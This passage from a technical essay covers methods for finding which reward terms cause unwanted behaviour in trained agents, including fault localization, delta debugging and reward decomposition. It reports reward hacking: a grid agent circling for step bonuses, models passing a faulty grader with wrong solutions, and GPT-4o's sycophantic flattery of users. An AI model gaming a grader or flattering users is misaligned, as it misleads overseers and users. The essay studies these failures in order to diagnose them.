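Kanwal and colleagues applied the same formulas to a robot's movements. They divided the robot's workspace into small cubes and recorded which cubes the tip of the arm passed through in each attempt at a task. They then scored each cube by how often it went with failure, and used the scores to predict whether new attempts would fail. They tested 34 formulas on 96,000 simulated attempts to pick up objects, with four models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The two best formulas, neither of them Tarantula or Ochiai, rated a randomly chosen failed attempt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one about 70% of the time (a score of 0.704, where 0.5 is guessing). The best rival method, which looks for unstable motion, scored 0.655. Predictions were less accurate when the researchers applied cube scores from the picking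 task to a different task.

That is better than chance, but not by enough to single out one cause. Kanwal and colleagues also count each cube once per attempt, however long the arm stays there, so that long attempts don't dominate the record. For the circling agent, this would discard the most useful information, that the agent keeps returning to the same places.

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) adapts the method to teams of language-model agents, scoring combinations of an agent, an action and a state. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses the same problem but scores each step by how anomalous it is. It keeps the top 20% of steps, plus the steps directly connected to them, and passes them to language models that decide which step was responsible. The paper states that its scores "guide candidate selection rather than establish causal responsibility".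 A ranking of reward terms could also be used to select candidates, with retraining instead of language models to determine which term was responsible.

Of these studies, *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) is the closest to reward debugging. It used the formulas to find which of a trained agent's decisions matter. The parts are the states the agent visits. A part is active when the agent follows its policy there, and inactive when the agent takes a simple default action instead, such as repeating its previous action. The first time the agent reached a state in an episode, it took the default action with a fixed probability, usually 0.2, and otherwise followed its policy. If it returned to that state later in the episode, it made the same choice.

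Each episode then passed or failed a condition. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an episode passed if the pole stayed up for all 200 steps. In MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds, it passed if the agent earned a reward of at least 0.8. After 5,000 episodes in each, every visited state had four counts: passes and failures with the policy's own action, and passes and failures with the default. States where the default action tended to go with failure ranked as important. Atari games have too many states to count separately, so Pouget and colleagues merged similar ones by shrinking each screen to 18 × 14 grey pixels. The ranking needed no retraining and took about 10 to 35 minutes per environment.

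Nobody knows the true ranking, so they tested theirs indirectly. They built "pruned" policies that follow the original policy only in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. They then measured how many states they had to restore, in order of rank, to recover 90% of the original performance. Some of the results, compared with restoring states in random order:

| Environment | States restored, ranked order | States restored, random order | Steps that follow the policy, ranked order | Steps that follow the policy, random order |
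|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The CartPole result is impressive because the agent kept 90% of its performance while making its own decisions on fewer than a quarter of the steps. The StarGunner result is much less impressive, because the pruned agent still followed its original policy on 99% of steps. The method had mostly removed decisions that the agent rarely had to make. The same is true to some extent of many of the Atari results. In 6 of the 23 games, no pruned policy recovered 90% of the performance, and in 9 of the other 17 the pruned policy followed the original on more than 90% of steps. The six failures happened because the agent kept meeting states that were missing from the ranking, where it took the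 default action. In Boxing, these were 75% of the states it visited. The comparison also favours the ranking somewhat, since Pouget and colleagues calculated a ranking with each of four formulas and reported the best result at each point.

In an experiment more relevant to debugging, Pouget and colleagues compared a good CartPole agent with a poor one, whose training they had stopped early. The two agents chose the same action about 80% of the time in the top-ranked tenth of states, against about 64% over all states. The poor agent had already learned most of the important decisions, so someone who looked for its mistakes only in the top-ranked states would have missed most of them. A ranking built around a specific failure may do better. Pouget and colleagues suggest that for a self-driving car, the condition could be whether it crashed, and the default action could be driving straight.

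### From correlation to experiment

Pouget and colleagues decided at random where to override the agent, so their counts come from an experiment. If failures are more common when the default action replaces the policy in some state, the replacement is probably the cause. McNamee and Chockler measured this effect directly. For each decision, they estimated the return when the agent takes its chosen action, and subtracted the average return when it takes a random action at that step and follows its policy otherwise. In 20 MiniGrid environments with lava to avoid, policies pruned with the resulting causal ranking performed about as well as those pruned with the fault localization ranking. They had hoped for an improvement, but the two rankings should perform similarly if random overriding already measures nearly the same effect.

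This shortcut doesn't work for reward terms, because deleting a term after training changes the log but not what the agent does. The designer would have to randomize the terms before training and treat each whole training run as one pass or fail. This could still take far fewer runs than testing the terms one at a time. Suppose there are five suspect terms, and the designer includes or leaves out each one by a coin toss in each of 60 runs. About 30 runs will include any given term and about 30 won't, so the same 60 runs provide a comparison for all five. Testing the terms one at a time would take 180 runs, with 30 for a baseline reward and 30 for each of five variants that change one term.

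Each comparison averages over rewards with and without the other suspect terms, so the ranking, like the Shapley value, can't show whether two terms cause the failure only in combination or each by itself.

Decisions can interact in the same way. Levin and Chockler (2024), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, argue that a single state rarely matters much on its own in complex environments, so they rank groups of states instead. They ran agents that took the default action in a random set of states and followed their policy in the rest. They kept small sets of policy-following states that were enough for success, and small sets of default-action states that led to failure. They then used principal component analysis to find states that tended to matter together, and ranked each group by how well the agent did when it followed its policy only in that group.

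In the Atari games Bowling and Krull, this recovered most of the original reward with fewer states than the single-state ranking. In other games it sometimes did worse. In Bowling, ranking states by how often the agent visited them worked about as well. Levin and Chockler infer that Krull has many states that matter little individually but a lot together. The equivalent in a reward function would be two step bonuses of 0.008 that cause circling only when combined.

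### OpenAI's goblins

The nearest case in a deployed system is OpenAI's investigation, published in April 2026, into why its models kept mentioning goblins. The reasoning was much the same as in Tarantula and Ochiai, although OpenAI did not use either formula to rank anything.

OpenAI first clearly noticed the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines as recurring expressions that have little to do with what the conversation needs. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked staff to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming. Mentions of creatures were even more common by the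 time of GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and Gizmodo reports that some users were complaining of goblins in "almost every conversation".

A second investigation looked at where the mentions came from. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. We can also calculate a Tarantula score for this personality by treating a goblin mention as a failure. If each mention came from a separate response, and about 2.5% of goblin-free responses used the Nerdy personality, the score would be 0.667/(0.667 + 0.025) = 0.96.

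This narrowed the search to one reward condition, but it didn't yet implicate the reward. The Nerdy personality came with a system prompt (instructions that the model reads before the conversation) that asked for playful language. The prompt alone could have produced some of the extra goblins. OpenAI says the prompt partly explained the quirkiness.

Next, with help from its coding agent Codex, OpenAI compared the reward scores of responses that the model had generated during reinforcement learning. It compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal intended to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

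This is better evidence than a count of which rewards were active. The Nerdy reward applied to every response under the Nerdy prompt, whether or not it mentioned goblins, so recording only whether the reward was active would have been useless, as it was for the step bonus. Comparing responses to the same task also removes a confounder, since responses to a question about folklore would tend to mention goblins whatever the reward.

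The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the difference was positive, and doesn't measure how large the difference was. It also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or a playful style that happened to include them. Training would make goblins more common in both cases, but the fix might differ. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the response would help distinguish the two cases without retraining.

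The Nerdy reward could explain goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but not the nearly proportional rise in responses without it. (In absolute terms, goblins could still be far rarer there.) OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from one condition to the others, and described a loop that could have made it worse:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the favoured responses contain creatures.
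3. The model produces creatures more often as training continues.
4. Developers reuse some of its responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers.
5. The next model learns the habit from the examples and produces still more of it.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so counting animal words would have been a poor test for failure.

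OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. This drop confirms that the mentions had been concentrated in that personality's responses, but retiring a prompt doesn't undo what the model has learned. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did with that personality turned off.

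OpenAI therefore added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). People outside the company noticed the instruction before OpenAI explained it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a post from the previous day by the AI commentator Ethan Mollick, who guessed that the model would otherwise "mention goblins a lot".

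### What retraining could add

OpenAI has good evidence that the Nerdy reward encouraged the model to mention goblins. The reward applied where the habit was strongest, it scored responses that mentioned goblins higher than comparable ones that didn't, and reinforcement learning makes highly scored responses more common. This is more than a correlation, because the last step is how training works. But the evidence can't establish how much of the habit would have appeared without that reward, or how it spread to the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reports no comparison between training runs that differed only in whether the Nerdy reward was present. Its fix both removed the reward and filtered the training data, so even if the next model never mentioned goblins, we couldn't tell which change was responsible.

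The design of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) could answer the first question. The study trained a language model in four ways, changing only the active reward terms and keeping the data, number of steps, seed and hardware the same. One version had terms for correctness, formatting and finishing within the length limit. Another added a term for reasoning in the language of the question, and a third included a term for obeying explicit instructions about language. The fourth received random rewards, which shows how much the training process alone changes behaviour. The equivalent for the goblins would be to train with the Nerdy reward, without it, and with random rewards, using several seeds for each.

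To find out how the goblins spread, OpenAI would also have to vary the fine-tuning data, training models in all four combinations of with and without the reward and with and without the recycled goblin examples. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a related experiment on small models. They used only supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment tests how the habit spreads but not whether the reward caused it. They trained models on answers that mentioned goblins, always with the same system prompt, and then tested them with other prompts. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit appeared mostly with that prompt, where the goblin rate was 62 percentage points higher than the average with others.

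The results changed when the models had already learned about goblins without any system prompt:

| Training on goblin answers | Goblin rate with the persona prompt | Average goblin rate with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

These figures are averages over three persona prompts. Much of the 68.0% comes from the first stage of training, so the fair baseline is the 46.4% in the row above. The second stage, which used only a persona prompt, still raised the goblin rate elsewhere by 22 points. Without the first stage, the same training left it at 0.4%. If OpenAI's models behaved the same way, recycled goblin examples could have spread the habit directly and also made the effect of the Nerdy training spread further.

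Direct transfer remains possible, because rewards can spread behaviour without recycled examples. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on coding problems with a faulty grader that accepted any solution if the model's own test function ran without an error. They trained with a single system prompt that described the model as an expert programmer. With that prompt, 50% of the model's responses were wrong solutions that passed its own tests. With three other prompts, the rate was between 42% and 55%, including 54% with one that told it not to reward hack. In their theory, behaviour is more likely to spread when the training prompt is closer to the model's default behaviour, and an ordinary programmer prompt is probably closer than a nerdy persona.

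The order of the repairs would therefore matter in a retraining test. If OpenAI had removed only the Nerdy reward and left the goblin examples in the fine-tuning data, the next model might have kept mentioning goblins, and it would have seemed that the reward had not caused the behaviour.

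## Delta debugging: finding the smallest set of reward terms that still produces the failure

Rankings can suggest which reward terms to test first, but the designer still has to decide which combinations to retrain the agent on. Delta debugging is a systematic way to choose them. It starts with something that fails, such as a long input that crashes a program, then removes pieces and reruns the program. It keeps each smaller version that still causes the crash, until removing any one remaining piece would stop it. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes the method and tries it on a version of the Mozilla web browser that crashed after 95 user actions.

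Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier version of the same work, reports that three of the actions were enough to reproduce the failure: opening the print dialog, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. The method also cut the web page involved from 896 lines to one. The two searches took 139 test runs and 35 minutes.

When applied to reward terms, the basic algorithm, ddmin, tests a set of terms by training agents on it. The set fails if the agents show the unwanted behaviour. The search starts with all the terms, split into n = 2 subsets.

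1. Split the current set into n parts of about equal size and test each part by itself. If a part fails, keep only that part and start again with n = 2.
2. If no part fails, test each complement, which is everything except one part. If a complement fails, discard the part it leaves out and continue with n − 1 parts, or 2 if that is larger.
3. If no complement fails either, double n (up to the number of terms) and return to step 1.
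4. Stop when every part is a single term and none of these tests fails.

Testing small parts shrinks the set quickly when one of them reproduces the failure, since a single such test can halve the set. A complement, which is the set with one part removed, is closer to the original reward and so more likely to reproduce the failure, but it removes fewer terms.

### A search through eight terms

In this constructed example, the agent moves about a grid and earns 1 for reaching the goal, with a discount factor of 0.99. The designer suspects eight other terms:

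1. a penalty for hitting a wall
2. a penalty for falling into a trap
3. an exploration bonus of 0.008 per move
4. a single bonus for picking up a key
5. a penalty for turning back
6. an activity bonus of 0.008 per move
7. a single bonus for opening a door
8. a penalty for dropping the key

As in the first section, circling increases the agent's total reward when the bonuses for each move add up to more than 0.01. The agent therefore circles only if terms 3 and 6 are both present. We assume for now that training always finds the best policy. The designer keeps the goal reward in every version and runs ddmin on the other eight terms.

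| Retraining | Terms kept | Does the agent circle? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1234, then 5678 | No | Split into four pairs |
| 3–6 | 12, 34, 56, 78 | No | Try the complements |
| 7 | 345678 | Yes | Discard 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3478 | No | Try the next complement |
| 9 | 3456 | Yes | Discard 7 and 8 |
| 10–13 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | No | Try the complements |
| 14 | 456 | No | Try the next complement |
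| 15 | 356 | Yes | Discard 4 |
| 16 | 36 | Yes | Discard 5 and stop |

The search finds the right pair after 16 retrainings, not counting repeats. Testing every subset would take 256, while removing each term separately would take only eight. This would also find the pair, because removing either bonus stops the agent from circling. When a failure has a single cause, whether one term or several, removing one term at a time is simpler for a reward of this size and takes fewer retrainings.

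Removing one term at a time doesn't reveal the cause when either of two terms is enough to produce the failure. With two bonuses of 0.02, for example, all eight single ablations show no effect. Here ddmin tests terms 1 to 4 (the agent circles), 1 and 2 (it doesn't), 3 and 4 (it does) and 3 alone (it does), and returns term 3 after four retrainings. The designer then removes term 3, sees that the agent still circles, and searches the other seven terms to find term 6. The whole process takes 11 retrainings, including a final check that removing both bonuses stops the circling. Zeller mentions searching the remainder, but recommends fixing the first cause before looking for another.

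The set that ddmin returns is "1-minimal", meaning that it produces the failure but removing any single term stops the failure. Removing two or more terms together might still leave a smaller set that fails. Ruling this out would require testing every subset of the returned set, and finding the smallest failing set overall would require testing every subset of the original terms.

If one term causes the failure by itself and every set containing it fails, ddmin needs at most about 2 log₂ n tests for n terms, which is 6 tests for eight terms and about 9 for twenty. In the worst case it needs n² + 3n tests, which is 88 for eight terms and 460 for twenty. Ablating each term separately always takes n tests, so ddmin saves the most when a long reward has one faulty term.

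### Defining the failure

ddmin requires the empty set to pass. In the example, the empty set leaves only the goal reward, and the agent walks to the goal. Suppose instead that the designer includes the goal reward in the search, and counts every agent that doesn't reach the goal as a failure. An agent trained on no reward at all has no reason to go to the goal. The empty set now fails, so the smallest set that produces the "failure" contains nothing.

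The published algorithm assumes that the empty set passes and never tests it, so it would return a single term instead of the empty set. If the goal reward were first in the list, the search would start by testing the goal reward with terms 1 to 3, which pass. It would then test terms 4 to 8, which would fail because they don't include the goal reward. Terms 4 and 5 would fail for the same reason, and so would term 4 alone. After these four retrainings, the search would return term 4, the bonus for picking up the key.

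Counting only circling as a failure avoids this result but doesn't completely solve the problem. Without the goal reward, a single bonus of 0.008 is enough to make the agent circle, because no other behaviour earns more. The search would then return term 6 and miss term 3. Defining the failure as circling and also keeping the goal reward in every version is safer.

Zeller calls a related problem the "precision effect". A random input of 10,000 characters crashed a typesetting program. When any crash counted as the failure, ddmin reduced the input to 3 characters. When the crash also had to happen at the same place in the program, ddmin reduced it only to 393. The 3 characters had evidently caused a different crash. But a stricter test makes the result larger, and a test that required exactly the same behaviour would make nearly all of the input seem relevant. For the circling agent, a reasonable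 test might be whether it keeps returning to the same few squares until time runs out, even if those squares differ between runs.

Some agents will neither circle nor reach the goal, perhaps because they fall into the trap or learn nothing. Zeller gives tests like these a third outcome, "unresolved". ddmin treats unresolved tests like passes, which can make the search longer. In one of Zeller's examples, the failure needs three of eight changes, a set with only some of the three is unresolved, and the search takes 19 different tests.

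A reduced version can also still produce the failure, but for a different reason. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, ran ddmin on the inputs to neural networks that detect security flaws in code. They removed pieces of each program for as long as the network still classified it as vulnerable, then checked whether the flaw was still there. The networks had correctly flagged well over 90% of the vulnerable programs, but this figure fell to around 60% when the researchers counted only programs whose reduced version still contained the flaw. These searches took little compute because the networks were already trained. The same check is useful for a reward. Once the search has finished, the designer can watch the agents trained on the reduced reward to see whether they misbehave in the same way as those trained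 on the original.

### Comparing a working version with a failing one

Often the designer has an earlier reward that worked. A more general algorithm, dd, can then search for the difference between the working and failing versions that causes the failure. It shrinks the failing version, as ddmin does, but also enlarges the working one. When a test passes, the set tested becomes the new working version. The two versions get closer until, ideally, they differ by a single change.

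For the eight-term reward with two bonuses of 0.008, this takes three retrainings:

1. Terms 1234 pass, so they become the working version.
2. Terms 123456 fail, so they become the failing version.
3. Terms 12345 pass, which leaves term 6 as the only difference.

The answer is correct but depends on the starting point. Adding term 6 causes circling only because term 3 is already there, and the search does not reveal this. However, dd is much faster than ddmin. Zeller needed over 700 tests to reduce a compiler-crashing C program from 755 characters to 77 with ddmin, but 59 to isolate a two-character difference with dd.

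The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, is this kind of problem. The previous model was the working version and the update was the failing one. OpenAI says its updates often combine many small adjustments that it has tested independently. This one included changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others". Only the feedback change is known to have added a reward signal, but delta debugging works for anything that developers can include or leave out. If these three were the only changes, there would be eight combinations, two of which OpenAI had already trained. Training the other six would have shown which combinations cause the flattery, but dd would have needed at most two of them.

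OpenAI's explanation is that changes which had each looked beneficial did the damage together. If that is right, they were like the two bonuses of 0.008, each of which is harmless without the other.

But the individual tests are weak evidence for this, because OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The combined update generally did well on the standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Since these tests missed the sycophancy in the combined update, they could also have missed it in a version with only one of the changes. The new feedback signal might have been enough to cause it alone. To find out, OpenAI could train a model with only that change and measure its sycophancy, ideally as a score, since a pass-or-fail result might not show a small increase. OpenAI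 has said it is adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, which would make this comparison possible for later updates.

Withdrawing the update showed only that the old version still worked. OpenAI had also reduced much of the harm a day earlier by changing the system prompt, which was useful but didn't show what went wrong in training.

Delta debugging can also search for repairs. Zeller found that turning on 31 compiler options together prevented the crash in the C compiler. He then reversed the test so that the search kept sets of options that prevented the crash. The search found one such option in seven tests and, after he removed it from the list, another in seven more. He warned that the first option was a poor workaround because it could change what the compiled program does.

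A designer could do the same with a list of possible edits to a reward. For the circling agent, these might include capping the bonus, raising the goal reward and lowering the discount factor. The designer would apply them all, check that the circling stops, and search for the smallest subset that still stops it. The designer would then have to judge whether the result is a good repair, since the search might return the lower discount factor, which changes how the agent values everything else.

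### When the assumptions don't hold

Delta debugging works best under three assumptions, which Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, state as follows:

- Monotonicity: if a set fails, every larger set that contains it also fails.
- Unambiguity: if two sets fail, the elements they have in common also fail.
- Consistency: every test gives a definite answer.

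Rewards can violate all three. Two bonuses of 0.02 violate unambiguity, since each causes circling and they have nothing in common.

Penalties can violate monotonicity. Suppose the goal reward is still 1, and each move earns a bonus A of 0.02, a time penalty of −0.015 and a second bonus B of 0.008. These add up to 0.013 per move, so the agent circles. It also circles with A alone, but not with A and the penalty, which add up to 0.005. ddmin returns A, which is a correct 1-minimal answer but doesn't show that deleting B from the full reward would also stop the circling. Ablating one term at a time from the full reward would show that deleting either A or B fixes the problem.

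Monotonicity can also save tests, because any subset of a set that passed should pass too. In the eight-term search, skipping these subsets would cut the number of retrainings from 16 to 8. But if monotonicity doesn't hold, the search may skip a set that would have failed.

Tao and Xue's method skips only some of the tests that monotonicity would make unnecessary. It keeps a running score that rises when a result agrees with monotonicity and falls when one contradicts it, and converts the score into a level of confidence. Before each such test, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and skips the test if the confidence is higher than that number. Adding the method to CHISEL, a tool that shrinks programs, cut processing time by 59.2% and made the final programs 6.7% smaller. Compared with ProbDD, an already fast method that estimates which elements matter, it took 22.0% less time and produced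 programs that were 3.0% smaller.

A reward search may include only a dozen or two tests, which is little data for estimating confidence. The designer can often do better by looking at the reward terms themselves. Adding a positive bonus for every move can only make circling more attractive, so the designer can safely assume monotonicity among such bonuses, but not for movement penalties or the goal reward.

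### Noisy tests

Consistency is the hardest assumption to satisfy, because results differ between seeds. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) studied a similar problem in simulations of machines. A "flaky" test can pass or fail under the same conditions. They tested software that assigns lifts to passengers, a wheeled robot that follows a track, and a robot arm controlled by a neural network. They shortened the recorded events or actions that led to a failure, without changing the trained networks.

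The basic method groups the original failures by type and picks the most common type as the target. It then runs each shortened test 30 times and accepts it if the target failure is still about as common as before (its odds may be lower by a factor of up to 1.68) and doesn't look measurably different.

Since this is slow, they also developed a faster version that runs each candidate once and provisionally accepts it if it produces the target failure. If it doesn't, the method does all 30 runs. Before finishing, it checks the provisional result with repeated runs and returns to an earlier candidate if they don't confirm it. This version was significantly faster in 6 of the 14 scenarios: two of six for the lifts, one of three for the wheeled robot and three of five for the arm.

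They then varied the number of repeated runs, using a version that also starts from natural stopping points in the simulation. More runs generally made the search slower, but didn't always give better results. The clearest benefit was on one of the wheeled robot's three tracks:

| Runs in each full check | Average search time | How often the shortened test reproduced the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 hours | 56% |
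| 20 | 4.2 hours | 79% |
| 30 | 3.3 hours | 100% |
| 40 | 12.1 hours | 95.5% |

These are averages over only five searches per setting, so the irregularities may be noise. The difference between 10 runs and 30 was statistically significant. For the lifts and the robot arm, the number of runs did not significantly affect how often the failure reappeared.

Valle and colleagues also found that the shortened tests reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. They suggest that random events have more opportunities to change the outcome of a long simulation. The same may not be true of reward functions with fewer terms. Removing an irrelevant term could make training more predictable, but removing a shaping term could leave the agent unable to learn.

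For rewards, each of the 30 runs would be a full training run. The eight-term search would take 16 × 30 = 480. A designer might settle for five seeds and a majority vote, but that makes mistakes quite likely. If 70% of agents trained on some reward circle, the chance that at least three out of five circle is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The vote therefore misses the failure 16% of the time. The search in the table follows the correct path only if the vote identifies all four failing sets, which has a probability of 0.84⁴, or about 49%. If agents trained on the other 12 sets circle 10% of the time, the vote wrongly counts each of those sets as failing 0.9% of the time, and the chance of following the correct path falls to about 44%.

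A missed failure is not always serious, since the search may still reach the same pair another way or return it with some unnecessary terms. A false failure is worse, because the search permanently discards all the other terms.

Using 15 seeds raises the chance of detecting each failure to 95%, and of detecting all four to 81%, but takes 240 training runs instead of the 80 needed for five seeds. With five seeds, the designer can reduce the number of runs to about 55 on average by training one agent at a time and stopping when three have given the same result. This doesn't change the result of the vote, but the runs can no longer all happen in parallel.

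The randomized design in the previous section takes about the same amount of compute as ddmin but doesn't depend on any single result. If the designer tosses a coin for each term in each of 60 runs to decide whether to include it, one unlucky seed makes little difference. However, if a failure requires four terms together, only about one run in sixteen would include all four. ddmin suits such failures better because it starts from a reward that already fails.

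### Cheaper tests

In a very small environment, such as the grid, the designer can directly calculate the policy that earns the most reward instead of training an agent. This removes the noise from random seeds, but the calculated policy may differ from the one training would produce.

The designer can instead test each set of reward terms with a probe run, a short training run that uses little compute. This works only if the failure appears early. An agent might head for the goal at first and discover much later that circling earns more reward, in which case a short run would not reveal the fault. Before starting the search, the designer should check that short runs on the full reward reproduce the failure.

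The designer can also continue training an existing agent on the reduced reward, but the result then depends on the agent they start from. If an agent already circles and never reaches the goal, removing both bonuses leaves it with zero reward everywhere it goes. It has no reason to change, so the bonuses would seem not to cause the circling. Conversely, an agent that already walks to the goal may keep doing so even under a reward that favours circling. To check for this, the designer can start from both kinds of agent. If they end up behaving the same way, the starting point probably doesn't matter.

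Software that repairs neural networks provides some indirect evidence about this shortcut. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, describe AutoTrainer, which tries out a repair by continuing to train the faulty network. In their comparison, choosing repairs at random and retraining often worked better. But AutoTrainer can make fewer kinds of repair, so its poor results may have little to do with how it trains.

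Valle and colleagues' approach of treating results as provisional and checking them later seems a good compromise. The designer could use probe runs to guide the search, and full training only to check the final set. In the eight-term example, this check would take three full tests to confirm that terms 3 and 6 cause circling together but that neither does alone. With 15 seeds each, that is 45 full training runs. If the set fails the check, the designer can go back to the last larger set that passes it.

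### Changing terms instead of deleting them

Deletion is a crude test when a term is useful but has the wrong weight. Mutation-based fault localization makes small changes to each part of a program, called mutations, and sees how the test results change. A method called MUSE assumes that changing a faulty part will tend to fix failing tests, while changing a correct part will tend to break passing ones. For each mutation, it calculates

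(share of failing tests fixed) − α × (share of passing tests broken)

where α balances the two shares. A part's score is the average over all its mutations.

Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to faulty neural networks in *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*. Their tool, deepmufl, makes 79 kinds of changes, or mutations, to a trained network, such as halving a layer's weights or replacing its activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input. The tests are examples that the network classifies correctly or incorrectly. Using the MUSE formula, deepmufl ranked the faulty layer first for 53 of 109 bugs from the programming forum Stack Overflow. DeepDiagnosis, the best of the tools they compared it with, detected 30. When deepmufl tested a random half of the mutations, it took half the time and still ranked the faulty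 layer first for 49 bugs.

For the original circling agent, with a bonus of 0.02 and a goal reward of 1, a designer might change one weight at a time, either dividing it by four or multiplying it by four. Dividing the bonus or multiplying the goal reward stops the circling, but the other two changes don't. If circling is the only test, both terms score ½, which correctly suggests that the problem is the ratio between them. Deleting terms would implicate only the bonus, because deleting the goal reward doesn't stop the circling.

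Testing these changes takes more computation for a reward than for a network, because deepmufl changes networks that are already trained, whereas an agent must retrain before a changed reward affects it. Two changes to each of nine terms would take 18 retrainings per seed, slightly more than the ddmin search. Kim and colleagues discuss a similar trade-off for neural networks, where mutations made before training are much slower to test than those made afterwards, but are more sensitive to the quality of the test data.

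It is also hard to know how well deepmufl's result would hold up on other bugs. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared four other tools, including DeepDiagnosis, on 22 faulty networks. Nine of these had real faults, the only ones from an earlier collection of 58 that could be reliably reproduced. On average, the best tool found 31% of the listed faults. For 20 of the 22 networks, another tool, UMLAUT, advised changing the last layer's activation function to softmax, a standard choice for classification. In 73% of those cases, the layer already used softmax.

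The tools scored low partly because the benchmark listed only one repair for each network. Humbatova and colleagues searched for other changes that worked at least as well, training every candidate ten times to allow for chance. They found an average of 69 alternatives per network with artificial faults and 28 per network with real ones. When they accepted these alternatives as correct, the best tool's score rose from 31% to 61%. A benchmark for reward debugging would have the same problem. If it listed the move bonus as the circling agent's only fault, a method that suggested a larger goal reward would be marked wrong.

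Kim and colleagues later added GPT-4 to the comparison. Given only the code and a short description of the task, it found 91% of the faults when they accepted alternative repairs. It usually offered five to ten suggestions, which made it more likely to include the right one, and it may have seen the Stack Overflow posts during training. Still, a list of ten possible faults is a good starting point for delta debugging, and a language model can produce one before the designer retrains any agents.

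## Reading the responsible term from the trained agent's value estimates

With delta debugging, a designer learns about a reward by retraining agents on pieces of it. Many trained agents already contain forecasts that bear on the same question. They choose actions by estimating Q(s, a), the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and then keeps to its policy. In value decomposition, the agent learns a separate estimate Q_c for each reward term c, weight included. Since the return is a sum over terms, so is the estimate:

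Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The agent still takes the action with the highest total, but the designer can now see where the total comes from. If the reward code returns only a single number, it first has to be rewritten to return each component separately. *TalkToAgent*, a 2025 system for explaining agents, prompts a language model to do this.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used these estimates to explain why an agent prefers one action, a₁, to another, a₂. Their "reward difference explanation" lists one number for each term:

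Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive number means the term favours a₁. For example, suppose the circling agent is one step from its goal and every move, including the last, earns the bonus of 0.02.

| | Step bonus | Goal reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn away and keep circling | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Step onto the goal | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Difference (Δ) | +1.98 | −1.00 | +0.98 |

The step bonus is the agent's only reason to turn away, and it outweighs the goal reward. This method is similar to the earlier comparison between desired and actual behaviour, but it doesn't require an example of the desired behaviour.

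The designer has to compare the estimates at a moment when the agent's next action affects its later rewards. Ten steps from the goal, this agent will keep circling whichever way it moves next, so every action has a bonus estimate of 2.00 and a goal estimate of 0, and the differences between actions are all zero. Reward decomposition explains single choices of action, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) discusses it with other methods that do so, separately from those that explain a whole policy.

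### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

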